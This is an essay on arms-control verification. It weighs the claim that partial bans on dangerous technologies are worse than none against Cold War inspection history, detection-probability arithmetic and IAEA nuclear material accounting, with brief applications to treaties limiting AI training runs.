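# Verification, inspection and threat reduction as answers to the claim that a partial ban drives dangerous technology underground

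## The claim that a partial ban is worse than none

Governments sometimes forbid a dangerous technology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 outlaw whole classes of weapon, and other agreements limit who may hold nuclear arms. Some states refuse to sign such treaties, others sign and cheat, and private groups are not parties to them. In practice, a ban is therefore nearly always partial, meaning that some actors evade it or never join. The remainder is the share of actors, effort or material that the ban fails to reach.

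Some people have long argued that a partial ban is worse than none, because careful people obey it while others carry on. The best-known version of this objection was made in 2000, in an argument about nanotechnology. The usual answer is verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to agreed rules, backed by ways of punishing cheats and helping states dismantle their weapons. Decades of experience with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons provide evidence on how well this answer works.

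### Joy's proposal and Merkle's reply

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Wired, April 2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule) might produce things that copy themselves and so, unlike a bomb, could spread from a single release. He also thought that people could make such things with knowledge alone, without the large facilities or rare materials that nuclear weapons had required. He considered defensive shields as an alternative but rejected them as too slow to arrive and at least as dangerous as the threat.

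Joy thought relinquishment would have to be verified, which he called "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to look more like legitimate work. Nuclear work in 1945 had been an easier case, because its military and civilian uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect radioactivity. For the new technologies he wanted checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, new protection for intellectual property so that firms could accept the transparency, and scientists with the courage to blow the whistle. His model was the regime for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale. That model is awkward because the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. Critics were also quick to point out that inspectors would have little to look for if, as the essay claims, knowledge alone is enough to use these technologies.

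Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had earlier helped to invent public-key cryptography, replied within three months in an interview with Ubiquity, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He lists the interview under June 27, 2000, as "Nanotechnology: Designs for the Future". *Merkle to ACM*, a short notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that he advised, preserves its main argument. Relinquishment, Merkle said, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all." He argued that if it is 99.99 percent effective, the 0.01 percent who ignore the call will develop the technology, and the most responsible parties will have taken themselves out of the field.

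The Foresight Institute used the same figure as Merkle. It co-sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology, in which Merkle took part, and released the first public version on June 14, 2000, as it announced in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). In an early text, the institute wrote that a 99.99 percent effective ban "would result" in development by the remaining 0.01 percent. The sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* by Neil Jacobstein (2006), has "could result" instead.

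Jacobstein supports the claim with two historical cases. States were breaking the biological weapons treaty, he writes, "on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". International cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons had been partly effective for several decades, but he notes that their raw materials were not widely available, whereas mature nanotechnology could run on carbon, which is abundant. The nuclear case fits the argument less well than he seems to think. Nuclear controls were far less than 99.99 percent effective, and if Merkle were right that anything under 100 percent is useless, Jacobstein could not call them partly effective.

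### Driving research underground

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee who had also been at Monterey, developed the objection in more detail in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He began with Eric Drexler, who wrote the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing. Drexler at first kept quiet about the idea because he feared its dangers. He then reasoned that others would think of it too, and later found that the physicist Richard Feynman already had.

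Reynolds argued that a ban on research would face four problems, which he labelled definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection. If legislators ban only "assemblers", the programmable devices that would put molecules together, all the preparatory work stays legal and only the final stages go underground. If they write the ban broadly, it covers chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Concealment is easy because the microscopes used in the field are cheap and researchers often build their own, so investigators have no enrichment plant or odd chemical purchase to find. Reynolds grants that telltale equipment will appear as the field matures, but thinks a ban would come too late by then. Requiring officials to approve research in advance would slow honest researchers without stopping hidden ones. The ban would also have to be perfect, because one that prevented 99.999 percent of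 the research but missed a few state projects would do about as much harm as no ban, leaving rogue states with a monopoly and everyone else without countermeasures.

The point about countermeasures is central for Freitas and Merkle (2004). In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they argue that attempts to block the research will fail and will mostly slow the defensive work of responsible groups. They also quote Reynolds, who says that German missiles fell on London, and not the reverse, because a British act of 1875 barred private experiments with explosives and rocketry. He expected controls on nanotechnology, biotechnology or artificial intelligence to push research into the hands of unaccountable scientists with poor safety precautions. The British example is weak support for this. The missiles came about seventy years after the act, and a law that bound only Britain doesn't show what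 would happen under an agreement that tries to bind everyone.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. No ban is complete.
2. Evaders can finish in secret.
3. A small effort is enough to be dangerous.
4. A ban stops responsible people from building defences.

The conclusion is that a partial ban is worse than none.

If a ban is incomplete, work can continue in secret, and a small effort is enough to succeed, then somebody who is competent and wants the dangerous technology may still get it. It doesn't follow that the ban is "not effective at all". Suppose that 10,000 groups would work on a technology if it were legal, and that each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. A ban that is 99.99 percent effective leaves one group and a 0.01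 percent chance of disaster. Even though that group works in secret and could cause the disaster by itself, the ban has cut the risk by a factor of more than 6,000.

This sum treats the groups as alike, and Merkle's remark about responsible parties suggests they are not. If 9,999 of them are harmless and the last, which will ignore any ban, has an even chance of causing a disaster, the ban removes no danger. Which assumption is more realistic depends largely on whether one fears accidents or abuse. An accident can happen in any laboratory, so fewer laboratories should mean fewer accidents, while deliberate abuse comes disproportionately from people who would ignore the ban anyway. Joy feared both, whereas Reynolds thought the real problem was abuse, and this difference may explain much of their disagreement.

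To get from "no better" to "worse", the critics need the premise about lost defences, and they need it with magnitudes attached. Let P₀ be the chance that someone builds and uses the dangerous thing when there is no ban, and P₁ the chance under a ban. Let H₀ be the harm if defences exist, and H₁ the greater harm if they don't. Leaving aside the medical and economic benefits that a ban would forgo, which the critics also count, the ban is worse than none when

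P₁ × H₁ > P₀ × H₀, or equivalently P₁/P₀ > H₀/H₁.

If defences would have prevented half the harm, a ban is worth having only if it cuts the chance by more than half. If they would have prevented nine-tenths, it has to cut the chance by more than nine-tenths. If no defence is expected, any cut is a gain. The four premises establish only that P₁ is above zero and that H₁ is above H₀, and the conclusion doesn't follow from this. It may be true of some technologies, but showing that requires estimates of the quantities.

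One version of the argument does not depend on defences. In *Wait a Nano-Second…*, a column of July 5, 2000, Reynolds and Kopel claimed that a ban makes evaders try harder. Drawing on Ed Regis's history of biological warfare, they wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union both gave germ weapons a low priority until the treaty, and that the Soviet Union then expanded its programme drastically because the United States was likely to comply, which made cheating more valuable. If bans generally work this way, P₁ is higher than P₀ and the ban is worse than none even where defences are useless. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a single treaty that had no inspections. Reynolds and Kopel add, again following Regis, that the weapons were never used, which they attribute to politics and culture.

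Freitas and Merkle favour a "carefully targeted moratorium or outright legal ban" on the most dangerous systems, such as autonomous machines that forage for materials and copy themselves in the open. They expect a small criminal minority to break it, as some people break narcotics laws, and they would respond with more monitoring, early detection and defences already in place. This is a partial ban, yet one of the two men had said four years earlier that partial bans don't work. The two positions are consistent only if his real objection was to losing defences, since a targeted ban leaves defensive work legal.

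### What the 99.99 percent measures

None of these authors based the 99.99 percent figure on measurements, and they use it to refer to different things. Merkle and Jacobstein have in mind the actors who ignore the ban, while Reynolds writes of the share of research that the ban prevents. One could also count material, as nuclear inspectors do.

What 0.01 percent amounts to depends on what is being counted. With roughly 190 states, it is about a fiftieth of one state, so a treaty with a single holdout already covers only 99.5 percent. If there are 10,000 laboratories, it is one laboratory. For effort, Reynolds notes that the American Congress had just passed a bill authorising nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. If that stands in for the total, 0.01 percent is $370,000, and the 0.001 percent in his own version is $37,000, which is hard to reconcile with "a few underground projects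 sponsored by rogue states". For material, 0.01 percent of a hundred tonnes is ten kilograms, and whether that matters depends on what the material is.

These measures can also give different results. Reynolds and Kopel write that the Soviet Union and quite a few smaller countries stepped up their germ-weapons work after the treaty, but the huge stockpiles of smallpox they describe were Soviet. A count of actors would give the Soviet Union the same weight as any of the smaller countries.

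### Who the evaders are

The critics' examples mix evaders with very different strengths. One is a state working in secret, like the rogue governments in Reynolds's article. A state has money, territory and the power to keep visitors out, but its programmes tend to have many employees and large buildings, any of which may expose the work.

Another is a known organisation, such as a company, a university laboratory or a military institute, that does forbidden work behind a legitimate front. Reynolds, for example, says that a nanotechnology programme could hide inside ordinary electronics or biotechnology projects. The authorities already know where such an organisation is but not what goes on there, which an audit, a surprise visit or a disaffected employee might reveal.

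Joy, who warned of "extreme individuals", most feared evasion by small groups. Jacobstein notes that non-state actors may well not sign any agreement, and Reynolds quotes an American admiral, David Jeremiah, who imagined "five smart guys from Somalia" turning the world upside down. Such a group files no reports and may leave almost no trace. But it also has very few resources, so the threat depends on whether a small effort is enough to produce a dangerous technology. The argument looks most alarming when the evader has a state's resources and a small group's invisibility, and few real evaders are likely to have both.

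### What the critics concede

Jacobstein himself accepts much of this reply. He writes that treaties may become easier to verify, "at least when the verifiers are more advanced than ...", and that sensors built with nanotechnology should widen the options for transparency. A ban broad enough to halt the verifiers' own research could end that lead. He also accepts that enforcement will always be imperfect, but thinks that unpredictable inspection, with predictable and swift consequences for violators, may turn out better than the available alternatives. He is discussing laws that might grow out of the Guidelines, not outright prohibition, and he warns in the same passage that rules which are too strict would drive research underground. But his point about deterrence applies to a ban too, because a cheat weighs the chance and consequences of being caught just as a careless laboratory does.

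Reynolds values professional norms because colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss, which is close to Joy's case for whistleblowers. Sean Howard's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), written from an arms-control perspective, took up Joy's alarm and called for an "inner space" treaty.

Inspection and swift consequences are part of a larger set of tools that also includes declarations and attribution. A declaration is a party's own report of what it holds and where. It gives inspectors something to check, and an undeclared site, one missing from the report, is itself evidence of a breach. Inspection means sending people or instruments to look at declared or suspicious places. Both tools bear on the premise that evaders can finish in secret. Attribution means establishing who made or used a prohibited thing, and enforcement is what other parties then do to the violator,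 from cutting off trade to using force. These two tools work mainly by discouraging cheating, which Reynolds and Kopel thought a ban made more tempting.

In threat reduction, one state pays for and helps with dismantling another's weapons, guarding its materials and employing its weapons scientists. An evader then finds less to steal and fewer experts to hire, so a small effort achieves less. Preventing the loss of defences is mostly up to the people who draft the ban. They can leave defensive research legal, as Freitas and Merkle would, though a cheat can then describe forbidden work as defence.

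## How large a hidden violation has to be before it matters

Merkle demanded that a ban be perfect, but people who design arms-control treaties gave up on that standard long ago. Seymour Melman, in an early study of inspection for disarmament, wrote that flawless reliability is "not only unattainable; it is not necessary for workability." The practical questions are how large a violation has to be to do harm, and whether the other parties would find out in time to respond.

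### Detecting a violation in time

Arms controllers usually credit the best-known version of this standard to Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for the Reagan administration. By his definition, verification is effective if it detects a significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. The same test appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the debate over the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Verification was meant to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, and so to discourage violations.

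According to Allan Krass's *The politics of verification*, written in 1985 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations had already used almost the same test but called it "adequate" verification. Reagan's officials preferred "effective" and at first meant something stricter by it. Eugene Rostow, his first arms-control director, also wanted treaty terms that would make ambiguous situations less likely. By the INF debate, "effective" meant much the same as "adequate". The INF Treaty did, however, let each side carry out inspections on the other's territory, whereas earlier missile agreements had relied largely on satellites.

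The definition amounts to an inequality:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the start of the violation to a usable capability. If a secret weapons programme takes 24 months, and the other parties need nine months to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out, somebody has to notice the programme within 15 months. Inspectors who notice it in month 20 have failed by this standard, even though they found the violation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the same reasoning to limits on artificial intelligence. He writes that if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, the discovery gives them information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

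Besides improving detection, the parties can satisfy the inequality by agreeing in advance on how they will respond, which saves time later, or by removing materials and equipment that a cheat would need, which lengthens the breakout time.

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, relied on this standard when he defended the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons before the Senate. He said the Soviet Union was in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to escape notice would not matter militarily, so it would hardly be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would come to light in time. His argument holds only if the largest violation that a cheat can hide is smaller than the smallest violation that matters. Critics who say that a small effort is enough to be dangerous are claiming that some technologies don't meet this condition.

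Conservatives did not accept Brown's argument even for missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* claimed that the treaties had not deterred Soviet violations and that these were often militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile and missile-tracking radars. But the United States knew about both. If the charges were right, they are evidence of a weak response rather than poor detection. The inequality also fails when nobody is willing to respond.

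### The chance of staying hidden

Suppose that inspectors and intelligence agencies have a chance d of discovering a secret project in any given year. The project then stays hidden for T years with probability

(1 − d)^T.

With d = 0.3 and T = 5, the chance that the project goes undetected is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. A system with a 30 percent chance of detecting the project in any single year therefore has about an 83 percent chance of detecting it within five years.

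Some of those discoveries come too late. If a response takes R years, only discoveries in the first T − R years count, and the chance of catching the project in time is

1 − (1 − d)^(T − R).

Verification is much more useful against slow projects than quick ones. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden project each year, they have a 76 percent chance of catching a five-year project in time when the response takes one year. They have only a 16 percent chance of catching a one-year project in time when the response takes six months. To raise these chances to 90 percent, they would need a yearly detection chance of about 44 percent for the five-year project and 99 percent for the one-year project.

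The formula assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. Often the years aren't independent, because a method of concealment that fools inspectors this year will probably fool them next year too. Suppose that half of all secret projects are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them, while the other half face a 60 percent chance of discovery each year. The average chance in the first year is still 30 percent, but after five years the share still hidden is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4^5, or about 51 percent, instead of the 17 percent the formula gives. Any lasting difference in how hard projects are to find has this effect, because inspectors find the easy ones first, leaving the hard ones.

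The chance of discovery may also rise as a project hires more people and puts up more buildings. If it rises in equal steps from 10 percent in the first year to 50 percent in the fifth, 15 percent of projects stay hidden for all five years, which is close to the result from the simple formula. But the discoveries come later. Half the projects are still hidden after three years, compared with about a third under the simple formula, and the remaining time may be too short for a response.

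Nobody knows the value of d, because the projects that inspectors never found are missing from the data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the record of nuclear agreements and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. An earlier version of the nuclear safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though in every known case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. By the timing standard, those were near misses. Both findings leave out any violations that remain undiscovered.

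Even a modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter a cheat. Let p be the chance of discovery over the whole project, G the cheat's gain from success and L its loss if the others find out. A cheat who simply weighs these up will hold back when

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently L/G > (1 − p)/p.

If the chance of detection is 90 percent, a penalty worth more than one-ninth of the gain is enough to deter a violation, but at 30 percent the penalty has to be at least two and a third times the gain. SIPRI reports that analysts disagreed over which probability a test ban needed. Those who took the detecting side's view wanted about 90 percent, while others thought 30 percent would deter a potential violator. Krass doubted that game theory could settle such questions, because the models were too simple and nobody could say what a hidden test was worth or how much political damage discovery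 would do.

Baker points out another problem with a low p. When monitoring is weak, a state may cheat because it expects the others to, even if it would prefer that everyone comply.

### What 0.01 percent leaves

The critics' figure of 99.99 percent does not show whether the remainder is large enough to matter. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a unit that helps judge this, called the significant quantity. It is the amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. For highly enriched uranium, the form used in weapons, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

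If the world has about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, 0.01 percent of it is 120 kilograms, which is nearly five significant quantities if the material is almost pure uranium-235. If states have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the same fraction is about seven tonnes. The chemical remainder weighs about sixty times as much but is much less dangerous. The uranium might destroy several cities. Seven tonnes of nerve agent could kill a great many people in crowded places but would be a small stock for an army.

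How the remainder is distributed also matters, even when the percentage is the same. One group with all 120 kilograms might have enough for four or five bombs. If twelve groups held ten kilograms each, none would have a significant quantity until they found one another and pooled their material.

Cold War analysts would accept a much larger remainder than 0.01 percent. SIPRI describes a proposed ban on producing new nuclear material for weapons. Its proponents would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That standard allows one percent of the stockpile to be produced undetected each year, which is 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or a tonne of plutonium. Krass calculated that one percent of the American stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. By the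 same calculation, 0.01 percent would be enough for at least ten.

This standard was less reckless than it sounds, because the superpowers already had so many weapons that another one percent a year would hardly have changed the balance between them. A state that had secretly produced the material would also still have had to build warheads, fit them to missiles or aircraft and work them into its military plans without anyone noticing. But Brown saw that the standard would be very hard to defend in public, since a president who called it adequate to let the Soviet Union make that many bombs a year in breach of a ban would probably have been front-page news in the New York Times.

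Weight is a poor measure of a violation when the hidden item can reproduce. A single viable sample of a contagious virus could be grown into more, and the self-copying machines that Joy feared could also multiply. The smallest violation that matters is then close to zero, and Brown's double bind gives no protection. Merkle's argument is much stronger here than for uranium or nerve agent, because a small hidden stock of either does not grow by itself.

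### Why cheating matters more as arsenals shrink

Ten hidden nuclear weapons are 0.2 percent of a permitted arsenal of 5,000 and 20 percent of an arsenal of 50. If the permitted number is zero, they give the violator a monopoly. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, drew this relationship in 1961 as a graph that people still call the Wiesner curve. SIPRI explains that as the number of permitted weapons falls over time, each side can accept less uncertainty, so the amount of inspection has to rise. The first cuts need little inspection because both sides keep enough weapons to retaliate. Krass adds that if the curve were extended to zero weapons, the acceptable uncertainty would be close to zero and the necessary inspection intolerable.

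Wiesner considered a case where each side keeps 200 missiles in concrete shelters. He estimated that an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles to have a 90 percent chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. It would have to hide some 800 beyond its own 200, and even a modest inspection system should notice that. He concluded that better inspection makes smaller arsenals safe. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* describes a similar principle behind the arms limitation talks, which was to permit forces large enough that only a violation too big to hide could overwhelm them. Wiesner's arithmetic assumes that each missile has one warhead. If each carries several, the attacker needs fewer missiles and has less to hide.

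Warheads and the material in them are harder to count than missiles. Wiesner estimated the uncertainty about past production at 50 to 500 large weapons if inspectors relied on physical measurements alone, though he expected further study to reduce it. An error of that size is tolerable when each side has thousands of weapons, but if each were limited to 100, a country that cheated might have several times its permitted number. He therefore wanted both countries to keep a small nuclear force until they had considerable confidence in the inspectors.

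Daley recalls that in 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. If they were right, how much a hidden weapon matters depends on what its owner could do with it against the forces that remain. In 2009 Schelling worried about rearmament races in a disarmed world. States that had given up nuclear weapons would still know how to make them, so they might be able to rebuild them quickly. In a crisis, each might start building because it feared that another already had. The race could start even if no state had cheated beforehand and a perfect count had found no weapons.

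Krass thought the Wiesner curve "almost certainly invalid" as a general description. Both superpowers had more weapons in 1985 than in 1961, so on Wiesner's reasoning they should have demanded less inspection. Instead, their demands had become more stringent. Krass suggested that suspicion grows with the level of armaments instead of staying constant, and an early critic had argued that disarmament could not get far without making states trust one another more. These are good reasons not to use the curve as a forecast, but weaker objections to its logic. Rivalry could have driven up both weapons and suspicion during those years, and a state with no arsenal left still has more to fear from ten hidden bombs than a state with 5,000 of its own. Wiesner expected military secrecy to become unnecessary once disarmament was well advanced.

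A complete ban is at the difficult end of the curve because nobody is allowed to keep the weapon as insurance. That insurance has to come from something else, such as defences, conventional forces or the ability to rearm quickly. In Wiesner's terms, the defences that Freitas and Merkle wanted would mean that a violation had to be larger before it mattered.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits.

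The number of inspections the United States wanted had fallen a long way by then. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". A later Western plan, also described in Time, called for at least 12 inspections a year on Soviet territory and 180 control posts around the world. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept inspections after all, but Moscow would allow at most two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Americans came down to ten, and by February 1963 to seven. In April, newspapers reported a further compromise, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test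 Ban*. That is a little more than four a year.

Some of this movement had a scientific basis. The American government reconsidered its demand for 12 inspections in the light of more reassuring studies, and The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that some observers thought progress in detecting underground tests had made even seven look unnecessary. Science could show that seven inspections were better than three, but not that seven were enough and three useless. Suppose that 70 tremors a year remain unexplained, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections have a 4 percent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 10 percent chance. If the country cheats once a year for five years, the chances of finding at least one test rise to about 20 and 41 percent. The chances would be higher if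 inspectors picked the most suspicious tremors, and lower if they could miss the evidence on the ground.

More inspections were also more intrusive for the country being inspected. Khrushchev, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, held that more than three would be tantamount to spying, while Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed. Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, told Kennedy that 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35 percent in Kamchatka, both small and remote areas. An agreement could have reduced the intrusion by allowing more visits there and fewer to the Soviet heartland. The Americans had said several times that they were willing to take this into account, but neither government had followed up with a specific proposal.

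The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The governments had given up a broad ban with imperfect verification for a narrower one that they could verify from a distance, but it let them legally keep testing underground. The nuclear powers had set off 178 tests in 1962. A ban that stopped all but four small secret ones would be a failure under Merkle's rule, even though it would have prevented about 98 percent of the tests.

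Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that monitoring capability alone does not determine whether verification is adequate. Technical evidence narrows the range of judgments, since instruments have known limits and evasion has drawbacks, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Daley, summarising her account, gives the example of decoupling, in which a cheat muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other traces. Opponents of a complete ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and said that any remaining possibility of evasion was disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult the evasion would be and what would happen to a cheat who failed.

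No number of inspections would have satisfied some opponents. SIPRI quotes a maxim of the American analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The maxim is true of every country by definition, so no evidence could count against it. Inspectors can prove violations but not their absence, so a critic who asks for proof of total compliance is asking for the same impossible 100 percent as Merkle did.

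Even ordinary evidence can support opposite conclusions. Krass describes a scheme in which one side moves its permitted missiles among a larger number of shelters and opens some at random for the other side's satellites to photograph. Suppose a state has 100 permitted missiles among 1,000 shelters and opens 50. On average, this should reveal five missiles if the state is honest, and seven or eight if it has 50 extra. If six are visible, someone who trusts the state can call the result consistent with compliance, and someone who doesn't can call it consistent with cheating. Opening more shelters would help distinguish compliance from cheating, but would also reveal more about where the missiles are.

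Daley uses the 1963 dispute as a warning about verifying limits on AI. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. He expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents then use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard, and meeting it takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Better tools for analysing the evidence may not break this cycle, because they can also extract secrets from data that a state handed over only to show compliance. His argument also depends on both states wanting some warning of what the other is doing, and a state that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to give that warning.

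Daley recommends that the parties test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, using agreed scenarios for cheating and publishing the range of uncertainty. A nuclear precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 comprehensive test ban. Its work took two decades, and Daley thinks an equivalent for AI would need much shorter cycles.

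## Counting declared nuclear material and missiles

Baker points out that the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both materials are rare and give off radiation, so the IAEA tracks them instead of looking for bombs. Its safeguards, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work much like a financial audit. The state keeps the accounts, and inspectors compare them with the material actually present. The United States and the Soviet Union later checked each other's missiles in a similar way, though missiles are easier to count than powders and liquids.

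### From declaration to conclusion

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, it must also describe the design of each plant before any material arrives there. The operator records what comes in and goes out, and periodically measures all the material on site. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the state then sends the IAEA an itemised list of the material's type, quantity, form and location. The accounts leave out ore, because they begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. A state may also take material out of safeguards for permitted military uses such as submarine reactors.

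Inspectors make their own measurements. They weigh containers, identify the contents with gamma-ray and neutron detectors, and send small samples to a laboratory for more precise analysis. They visit when the operator takes inventory and may return between inventories.

Seals and cameras cover the time when no inspector is present. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Some seals are simple devices with unique markings, while others have a fibre-optic loop and electronics that log each opening. Inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement if the seal is intact. Seals can also break by accident, so inspectors who find a broken one have to measure again.

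Finally, the IAEA compares the state's reports with its own findings and with outside information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec credits this cross-checking for the system's success. Each year, the IAEA concludes either that a state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use or, more broadly, that all of the state's nuclear material did. The broader conclusion is open only to states that have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 72 states had the broader conclusion at the end of 2020 and 103 had only the narrower one, 44 of them because they had no additional protocol in force.

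The conclusions cover even less in states with nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA vouched only for the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and for selected facilities in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States.

The IAEA's goals depend on how much material a bomb takes and how quickly a state could turn it into bomb parts. For plutonium, the significant quantity is only 8 kilograms. The table sets the glossary's conversion times beside the detection goals given by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

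| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide and other compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

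NPEC's *Unsafeguardable* quotes the IAEA, which defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The IAEA's detection goals are loose by that definition, because a well-prepared state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in less than the month allowed for detection. The conversion times apply to a state that has already built and tested everything else, and they leave out transport and final assembly. But a state that planned a diversion would have good reason to prepare. The IAEA may also relax the goals for states with an additional protocol, once it has concluded that they have no undeclared material or activities.

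### Losses that look like measurement error

A state that takes material from a declared plant can deceive the inspectors in two main ways. It can keep honest accounts and hope that the loss passes for measurement error, or it can falsify the accounts and hope that nobody checks the right container. The IAEA uses the material balance against the first method:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

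If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 560, 40 kilograms are unaccounted for. In a store of intact fuel assemblies, that figure should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. But a reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium, so the operator has to measure liquids, powders and waste. The figure there is hardly ever zero, even if nobody has taken anything.

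Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent. The standard deviation of the balance is then 80 kilograms. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever more than 132 kilograms, or 1.65 standard deviations, are missing, a plant that has lost no plutonium will set off a false alarm in 5 percent of years. To set off the alarm 95 percent of the time, a real loss has to be 132 kilograms above that threshold, or 264 kilograms in total. This is 3.3 standard deviations, or 33 significant quantities. A loss of 80 kilograms has about a 26 percent chance of setting off the alarm, and a loss of 8 kilograms has a 6 percent chance, barely above the false alarm rate.

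This calculation was once official policy. *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) reports that until the mid-1980s, the target for reprocessing plants was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms or 3.3 percent of annual throughput, whichever was larger. Marvin Miller of MIT calculated in 1990 that the threshold for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant would be 246 kilograms, evidently assuming an annual throughput of about 7,500 kilograms. The IAEA's revised criteria of 1991 no longer mentioned the target, and Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suspected that the omission also hid how poorly the method performed.

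Lyman argues that measurement has improved little since Miller wrote, because the IAEA still expected an error of 1 percent in 2001. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same figure, but notes that it comes from operating experience in the 1970s. The unchanged figure is therefore weak evidence about what modern instruments can do.

The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. For a plant that processes 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year or less, 3.3 percent of the plutonium is at most 8 kilograms, so the annual balance can detect the loss of one significant quantity. An undated study from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that a plant handling 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year could meet the detection goals for slow diversion if its designers built in suitable features. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms would need additional measures. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's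 *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) claimed that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of enough material for many bombs in time, and urged governments to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

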